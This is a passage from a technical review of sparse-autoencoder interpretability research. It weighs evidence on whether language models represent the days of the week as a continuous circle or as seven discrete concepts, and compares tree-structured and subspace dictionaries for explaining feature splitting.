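Another participant had predicted that the weekday latent would first split into three, enough to span the plane of the circle, and then into seven mutually exclusive ones. Splitting would then stop, at least until the dictionary began to mix the days with other concepts. If the circle represented continuous time, we would expect further splits into parts of days.

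### Finding the circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension. They reasoned that a large dictionary would cover such a feature with many latents pointing in similar directions, so a cluster of similar latents might describe one feature. Their search had three steps:

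1. Group the latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, they linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours, removed links below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster.
2. Switch off every latent outside the cluster and collect the reconstructions of inputs on which at least one latent in the cluster fires.
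3. Plot these reconstructions along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

In both models, one cluster had the seven days arranged in order around a circle. In GPT-2, the circle usually appeared in the second and third components because the first component measured intensity, so the whole shape is more like a cone.

The rule for Mistral can find such a circle even though distant days point in very different directions. Seven evenly spaced directions in a plane each have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours and -0.22 with those two steps away. Only the links between neighbours pass the threshold, but they connect all seven.

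Engels and colleagues saw nothing between adjacent days in these plots. This is weak evidence that the network has no activations there, because they plotted reconstructions, which can fail to show activations that lie between two latents' directions.

The Mistral plot showed "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and the plot for months showed "winter" between December and January. So other concepts can lie between neighboring days or months, but these also have names, and their positions don't show that the network represents every moment in between.

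### The separability and mixture indices

Engels and colleagues wanted to distinguish features that need two dimensions from pairs of simpler features. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can make them statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. A feature is also reducible if a rotation and shift can show that it is a mixture, in which some of the points lie in fewer dimensions, separate from the rest. Their example of a mixture is a code for dog breeds with a separate dimension for each breed.

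Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so they use two indices. The separability index of a feature $f$ is

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates, and the minimum is over all rotations. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other. A minimum near zero suggests two independent features.

The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line:

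$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,c}\ P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot f + c)^2\big]}\Big)$$

The vector $v$ and number $c$ set the line's direction and position, and $\varepsilon$, here 0.1, determines the width of the band. A high score suggests that some of the points belong to a one-dimensional feature.

They ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by $S(1-M_\varepsilon)$, averaged over several planes. Weekdays came 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. The indices can therefore help researchers find circles without knowing in advance which concepts to look for.

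However, the separability and mixture indices are poor at distinguishing a continuous circle from seven separate points. Suppose the days are equally common and lie exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon. The separability index is then 1.95 bits, well above zero. The mixture index is 0.29, compared with 0.22 for points spread evenly around a circle, because a thin band can contain at most two of the seven corners. Under the strict definition, the seven points are a mixture, because a line through two corners contains two sevenths of the data, but they would still score well on both indices.

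### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle in weekday arithmetic. They gave each model 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of starting day and interval from one to seven days. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered only 8, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 has a weekday circle too, so having one isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

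For Mistral and Llama, Engels et al. trained a linear probe to find the circle within the top five principal components of the activations on the day's token. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

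The plane from the dictionary worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the activation within the dictionary's plane raised the new answer's score above the old answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. At layer 6, the dictionary's layer 8 plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted layer 8 plane had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the weekday latents together represent something the network uses.

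But a network with seven separate day concepts would respond to these swaps the same way, because every swap ends at a real day. Engels and colleagues also tried positions all over the plane and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only the highest-scoring day at each position, which would divide the plane into wedges whether the network's response changed gradually or abruptly.

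### Whether the distinction is real

Another participant in online discussions of splitting objected that "continuous but cut into pieces" and "discrete but very similar" aren't different hypotheses. Computers store activations with limited precision, so every feature is discrete. But using exact real numbers would hardly change the network's behaviour, so every feature is also approximately continuous.

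If a feature is continuous rather than a set of separate values, some inputs should produce activations between the named values, and the network's response should change gradually across them. We can also test whether the network uses the order of the values, although it could do the same with separate values that have an order. Limited precision doesn't affect these tests for the days of the week, because the days are about 51 degrees apart on the circle. For a feature with thousands of closely packed values, the tests might give the same results under either hypothesis.

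### Do activations fall between the days?

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday". At layer 30, "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next. In Anthropic's notes, Chris Olah had suggested this kind of evidence for continuity, using the example of midnight on Tuesday.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured how large these shifts are in Llama-3.1-8B. They combined 22 clock times with each day in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Early and late times moved the activation in the expected directions, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

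The model represented the time of day mostly outside the plane of the circle. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation halfway to the next or previous day along the circle, the model's predicted time changed by at most about a minute. Moving it the same distance in the direction that separated late from early, with the movement along the circle removed, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. If a dictionary learned a latent for Monday mornings, that latent would therefore probably combine "Monday" and "morning" rather than be a smaller piece of the weekday circle.

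Positions between days could also represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle, and at an even split their radius was 21 to 27 percent smaller. They stayed about as close in angle to one of the two days as before. Averaging the activations would have hidden this, because the average of a Monday group and a Wednesday group can fall near Tuesday even if no activation does. The result is less clear for neighbouring days, whose groups were too close to separate cleanly.

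They also looked at 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text, each ending in the name of a day. The activations for each day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To see how much of this scatter came from the context, they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters.

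This subtraction wouldn't have hidden movement around the circle. If a context turned all seven days a little towards the next day, their average would stay at the centre and the turn would remain visible. But the excerpts leave out context that comes after the day. These models read from left to right, so in "Tuesday night", the activation on "Tuesday" can't contain information about "night". The tests with clock times avoid this problem by putting the time first.

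This is fairly strong evidence that weekday names don't fill the circle in Llama-3.1-8B. It doesn't rule out every in-between meaning, and these tests didn't include the word "weekend".

### Does the output change gradually?

Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's output changes smoothly between days. They took the average activation for each day at layer 19, moved in small steps from one average to the next, and asked the model what day it was. Between Wednesday and Thursday, for example, the probability shifted gradually from one answer to the other.

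In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did something similar at layer 28, following a smooth curve through all seven averages. Moving along the curve made the model name each day in turn, while moving in a straight line between distant days made the probability jump between days that weren't neighbours. Outputs along the curve were also closer to the model's normal outputs, at an average distance of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for straight lines.

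Distances along the curve also correlated at 0.99 with distances between the corresponding outputs. But Gupta and colleagues point out that this correlation uses only the averages for the days themselves, so it doesn't test the points in between. The order of the answers isn't surprising either, because a curve from Monday to Thursday through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday should produce those answers even if the network never uses the points between days.

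Smooth probabilities can also come from two separate concepts. Suppose Wednesday's score minus Thursday's falls steadily from 4 to -4 as we move the activation from Wednesday to Thursday. If we consider only these two answers, the probability of Wednesday is 0.98 at the start, 0.88 a quarter of the way along, 0.5 in the middle and 0.02 at the end. This can happen even if the network never produces the activation in the middle.

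Gupta and colleagues found that the result depends on which layer they intervene at. At layer 28, close to the output, they also saw a fairly smooth change. When they moved the activation at layer 2 instead, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The later layers seem to pull positions near a day towards that day.

They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 affects a late layer, and compared the effect at points between the days with the effect at the days themselves. The table gives the ratio for changes along the circle and for changes in all directions combined.

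| Model | Along the circle | All directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

All three models are more sensitive to changes along the circle at points between days than at the days themselves. For all directions combined, this difference is modest in Llama and Mistral and almost absent in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, part of the effect comes from the scores for the weekday names, but a weaker pattern remained after the researchers removed those names from the possible outputs.

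Earlier work found that networks tend to be less sensitive around activations that occur naturally. That would suggest that the seven days are natural states and the gaps between them are artificial, but Gupta and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably low sensitivity indicates a natural state. I give more weight to the missing activations between days than to the sensitivity pattern.

### Does the arithmetic go around the circle?

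Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "three days after Friday" by treating the days as numbers, adding the interval, and converting the sum back into a day, instead of rotating three steps around the weekday circle. The addition happens around layer 18, at the last token of the question. At that position, they couldn't reliably find a weekday circle until layers 22 to 25.

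When Feucht and colleagues took the part of an activation that carried the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. Inserting the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem likewise tended to produce 14. The model couldn't have recovered 14 from a position on a circle of twelve months, because 2 and 14 would be the same point.

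The numbering is less consistent for weekdays. One experiment's results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while another worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. But they found that 15 of the 28 neurons they identified for ordinary addition were also important for weekdays, so the evidence for addition doesn't depend entirely on the numbering.

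The model's mistakes fit this account, but only weakly for weekdays. With Monday as 1, Llama answered 95.2 percent of questions correctly when the sum was at most 7, and 87.8 percent when it was between 8 and 14. Accuracy fell to 25 percent for larger sums, but those questions also had longer intervals. For months, accuracy fell more sharply, from 100 percent to 68.1 percent, as soon as the count passed December. If the model were rotating around a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing any other month.

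This is consistent with the earlier swaps. The network can use the circle on the day's token to identify which day the question mentions, and later layers can turn that day into a number. The computation therefore uses the order of the days, but it needs only whole steps, so it gives no reason to expect the points between them to be meaningful.

### Should splitting stop at seven?

The tests in Llama suggest that weekday latents reflect refinement rather than tiling, with seven sub-concepts that happen to lie on a circle. The decoder directions alone could easily suggest tiling, because the latents would have the same order and span the same few dimensions either way.

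Bhalla and colleagues found that different kinds of autoencoder all learned latents selective for particular days. To map where each latent responded, they sampled points in the space around the circle and coloured each one by its strongest latent. Such a map always divides the whole space into regions, including gaps where the network has no activations, so its boundaries don't show that those gaps are meaningful. TopK autoencoders separated the days by angle, while those with an L1 penalty used straighter boundaries.

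Even so, splitting may not stop at seven latents. "Weekend" could get its own latent, and so could a day combined with a common context, such as "Monday in a news report". The online comparison covered only two widths, so we can't tell from it whether the number of single-day latents stays at seven as the dictionary grows. To test the prediction, we would need several widths and a way to distinguish latents for new combinations from latents that split a single day further.

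The weekday result may also not apply to other feature manifolds. Texts use only seven names for the days, whereas temperatures and colours can take many intermediate values. Gupta and colleagues chose the most studied circle, but acknowledge that its few values may make it especially likely to look discrete.

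## Do dictionaries built for trees or subspaces undo the splitting?

Few families of split latents will be studied as closely as the days of the week, so a more general test is to train a different kind of dictionary on the same activations and see whether the split goes away. If the narrow latents are children of a broad feature, a dictionary designed to represent hierarchies should keep the broad latent alongside them. A dictionary whose units can have several dimensions should merge the narrow latents into one unit if they tile a continuous feature.

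*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) states the idea behind this test, that every such method implicitly encodes a hypothesis about how activations arise. But a good fit supports the hypothesis only if a dictionary built on a different hypothesis would have fitted worse.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each containing the smaller ones. The reconstruction loss is

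$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{S}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. For Gemma 2 2B, the set of sizes $\mathcal{S}$ ran from 2,048 to 65,536 in five steps. The first 2,048 latents therefore have to reconstruct every activation without help from the rest.

The poodle example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "dog" latent but not the poodle latent, and a poodle token has activation $u+v$. The smallest dictionary's squared error is 1 if the "dog" latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. With an L1 penalty at both sizes, absorption lowers the total L1 by 1.586, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above 0.63. If both latents are among the first 2,048, every nested dictionary contains both, and nesting no longer discourages absorption.

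In a toy model with a tree of 20 features, a standard autoencoder absorbed the parents and a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the tree almost exactly. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues compared theirs with a BatchTopK autoencoder:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

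Training took about 50 percent longer. The network was the same in both cases, so the difference in absorption is strong evidence that most of it came from the training objective.

It is much weaker evidence that the network's features form a tree. A small dictionary has to describe everything with few latents, so its latents will be broad whatever the network represents. For example, if hues lie on a circle and share a "colour" direction, the smallest dictionary would probably learn a "colour" latent, and the larger ones would add latents for ranges of hue. The result would look like a parent with children, even though the hues are continuous.

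Nesting can also distort the parent's latent. In the toy model by Chanin and colleagues, if the smallest dictionary had one latent for both parent and child, its best direction would lean about 13 degrees from the parent's direction towards the child's.

### Dictionaries with an explicit tree

A Matryoshka autoencoder doesn't record which latent is the parent of which. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the relationship into the dictionary. Each top-level latent has its own small autoencoder, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and runs only when the top-level latent fires. The reconstruction is

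$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in T} \big( f_j(x)\, d_j + U_j\, s_j(x) \big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of active top-level latents, $s_j(x)$ is the output of latent $j$'s small autoencoder, and $U_j$ maps that output back to the full space. Only one sublatent per parent can be active at a time. In one example, a latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

On Gemma 2 2B, this design had lower reconstruction error and less first-letter absorption than a TopK autoencoder, and its absorption grew more slowly with width. Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. In all six language pairs, these sets of latents were more similar in the hierarchical dictionary than in the TopK autoencoder, which suggests that the hierarchical dictionary had fewer duplicate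 latents for the same concept.

The improvement in reconstruction is hard to interpret because the hierarchical dictionary can have up to twice as many active units as a TopK autoencoder with the same $k$. With 32 active top-level latents, for example, it can also use 32 sublatents. The design also allows tiling, since a "colour" latent with 16 sublatents spaced around a circle of hues, one active at a time, would meet all its requirements.

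*Tree SAE*, from May 2026, examines what makes two latents parent and child. The usual criterion is activation coverage, which requires the parent to fire on nearly all the inputs where the child fires. This can accept unrelated pairs. For example, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it covered the latent for those two words.

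The paper therefore adds a reconstruction condition. Let $p$ be the direction of a linear probe that detects the child's concept, and let all vectors have length one. The score is

$$\min\big(p \cdot d_{\text{child}},\ p \cdot d_{\text{parent}}\big)$$

A high score means both latents help reconstruct the child's concept. For a poodle direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, accurate "dog" and poodle latents both score 0.71. The political latent scored much lower when the time latent was its parent.

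The two conditions rule out different errors. An absorbed parent passes the reconstruction condition because its decoder direction is still correct, but it fails the coverage condition because it does not fire when the child does. Unrelated latents can pass coverage but fail reconstruction. Tiles that share a direction pass both, because the "colour" latent fires for every hue and helps reconstruct each one.

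The Tree SAE enforces coverage by setting a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. This makes absorption within an assigned pair impossible, but the latent for "short" could still absorb "starts with S" if it were assigned a different parent. A nested loss like that of the Matryoshka autoencoder encourages the reconstruction condition, and training periodically moves unused latents to new parents.

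In tests on GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and much less than TopK SAEs. They reconstructed activations better than both but had more dead latents. Latents with the same parent fired together less than 3 percent of the time, which would be expected if they represented mutually exclusive sub-concepts, but also if each covered a narrow range of a continuous feature.

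The same tests included an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which had the best reconstruction of all but did worse than TopK on absorption and splitting. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found a tree of features.

### How many directions a subspace needs

If latents split because a feature has several dimensions, the remedy is a unit with several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin by counting how many ordinary latents such a feature requires. Suppose the feature occupies $q$ dimensions, lies at distance $t$ from the bias, and can use at most $k$ latents per input. To reconstruct every value with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, when $k$ is less than $q$, the dictionary needs at least

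$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. This minimum is called a covering number, because the spans of small groups of directions have to cover the whole feature. On a circle with one latent at a time, 32 evenly spaced latents keep the error within 10 percent of the radius, and 315 keep it within 1 percent. In higher dimensions, the result depends heavily on $k$. The table shows how much the bound grows for a four-dimensional feature when the permitted error is ten times smaller.

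| Latents allowed per input | Growth in the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 10 times |
| 3 | 2.2 times |
| 4 | None, since four directions suffice (five if activations can't be negative) |

This shows when accurate reconstruction requires tiling, but not whether training leads to it. Dalili and Mahdavi use the L1 penalty to address that second question. Suppose the dictionary already has $q$ perpendicular directions that span the feature. The penalty shrinks each activation slightly, which leaves an error along every axis. A new direction between the axes can reduce several of these errors at once, so adding it lowers the loss even though the existing directions already span the feature. They also prove that if the dictionary contains two copies of a direction, rotating one of them slightly lowers the loss.

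This result extends the earlier circle calculation to any number of dimensions, but it too assumes ideal activations, which a plain ReLU encoder may not produce. Dalili and Mahdavi also say it doesn't cover TopK autoencoders.

Their own TopK experiment on artificial data fits the covering argument better than a general preference for tiling. They counted how many latents made up 90 percent of a feature's contribution. A 16-dimensional feature needed about 32 latents when 64 could be active per input, but 647 when only 32 could be active, and reconstruction was worse. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed near 8 at both settings. Both 32 and 8 equal $2q$, where $q$ is the feature's dimension, as in the plateau that Michaud and colleagues found. These autoencoders therefore seem to have used two latents per axis until the limit on active latents became too tight.

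### Groups of latents in GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, replaces single latents with groups that each have several decoder directions. It keeps the groups whose activations have the largest combined size, and lets every coordinate in an active group take any positive or negative value. A penalty discourages the use of more dimensions than a group needs. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if this penalty isn't too strong, the best solution for a single feature that fills a sphere uses one group.

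The main comparison of SASA with other autoencoders used GPT-2 small. SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. The other autoencoders had the same total of 24,576 directions, target of 120 active numbers per token, and training data. The table shows how well GPT-2 still predicts text from the reconstructions (100 percent means no loss), the average absorption in ten families such as weekdays, countries and animals, and how accurately written descriptions of a unit predict when it fires.

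| | Prediction quality | Family absorption | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA halved absorption, though its reconstruction was somewhat worse and its units were somewhat harder for people to describe. But the absorption test scored a whole SASA group as one unit and each ordinary latent separately, so a group could hold a parent direction and several children without counting as absorbed. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions, family absorption rose to 43.4 percent, close to the Matryoshka figure.

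The first-letter test avoids this problem because it scores individual coordinates for every method. SASA did better there too. Its main latents were completely inactive in 8.7 percent of cases, compared with 21.4 percent for BatchTopK. BatchTopK was the best of the other three, so Matryoshka showed no advantage on this measure, despite its large advantage on Gemma. The models and sparsity levels differed, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rank these methods from one comparison.

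SASA did merge some latents that look like tiles of a continuous feature. In Mistral 7B, one group contained all twelve months in order around a ring. In GPT-2, however, one group responded to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. This grouping is not evidence that days and years are values of one continuous feature. A six-dimensional group can hold several small families of concepts, and the training objective favours packing them together if they seldom need separate groups.

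The penalty on extra dimensions only partly corrects this. On artificial data, groups that matched one-dimensional features had an effective dimension of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it. A researcher who didn't know how the data was made would have concluded that these features had about four dimensions.

### Blocks in vision models

The block-sparse featurizers that Fel and colleagues used on the curve detectors follow the same principle as SASA. If $B$ is the number of active blocks, where a block is a group of directions that switches on as a unit, the ideal version minimises

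$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda B$$

The penalty doesn't depend on how an active block divides its activity among its directions. This makes sense if the feature is the whole subspace, because rotating the axes within a subspace doesn't change which points it contains.

On Fel and colleagues' artificial manifolds, three versions of the method reached an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. They scored the ordinary autoencoder on its best directions, using as many as a block contains. But they generated the data as a sum of manifolds in separate low-dimensional subspaces, which is what the method assumes.

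The artificial data is still useful for checking that a wrong hypothesis fits badly. Another method also uses multi-dimensional units but assumes that each activation comes from a single subspace, and it scored only 0.38. When Fel and colleagues let it sum several subspaces for each activation, the score rose to 0.88. Multi-dimensional units were therefore not enough without the right rule for combining them.

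Nobody knows the true features of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. Reconstruction quality can't be used to choose a block size either, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to record which units fired, their activations, the remaining error and the dictionary itself. Recording which units fired takes far fewer bits with blocks. With the sizes from the SASA experiment, specifying 120 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 1,089 bits, but specifying 20 active groups out of 4,096 takes only 179.

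This saving doesn't guarantee a shorter total description, since badly chosen blocks would leave a larger error to record. At a fixed level of accuracy, blocks gave a shorter description than single latents at every width and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions worked best. This is better evidence than reconstruction accuracy, because description length includes the complexity of both methods. But the calculation treats every combination of latents as equally likely. If some latents usually fire together, a code that used this pattern could describe the ordinary dictionary in fewer bits, and the gap would shrink.

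Fel and colleagues also gave each block 16 dimensions and found that it used only about three on average. We would need the same measurement on data with only one-dimensional features to know whether three is more than simple directions would give. SASA's figure of 4.2 shows why that control matters, although it comes from a different method and measure.

Language models may be different, even if most features in DINOv3 have several dimensions. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would fit language poorly if applied directly, and they expect hierarchical or overlapping features to need other designs.

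### Fitting both to the same latents

Refitting can test why particular latents split only if a researcher fits both a tree and a subspace to the same family of latents and compares them on new inputs. None of these studies does so. Muchane and colleagues compare their tree with TopK, and *Tree SAE* includes no comparison with a method that has multi-dimensional units. Fel and colleagues compare blocks with single directions and other multi-dimensional methods, but not with a tree. Dalili and Mahdavi come closest, because they train SASA and a Matryoshka autoencoder on the same activations, but they measure which dictionary has less absorption overall, not which one better describes the weekdays or the animals.

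A small calculation shows what the missing comparison could reveal. Suppose a family of latents shares a direction, and we fit the variation around it first with a tree that has eight children, only one of which can be active at a time, and then with a two-dimensional subspace. The table gives the share of the variation that each fit leaves unexplained.

| What the network represents | Tree with eight children | Plane |
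|---|---|---|
| A continuous circle | 5% | 0% |
| Eight separate siblings | 0% | 71% |
| Seven days on a circle | 0% | 0% |

A tree fits a continuous circle almost as well as a plane does, and with 24 children it would leave 0.6 percent unexplained. A good fit by a tree is therefore weak evidence against tiling. A plane fits eight separate siblings very badly, so a poor fit by a plane would be strong evidence against a simple circle. However, a plane would also be a poor fit for a curve that bends through six dimensions.

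Both models fit the weekdays perfectly, so a dictionary of blocks would merge the seven days even if the network represents them as separate concepts. Description length could distinguish the two models, since recording which of seven equally common days is present takes only 2.8 bits, while recording a position in the plane takes two numbers.
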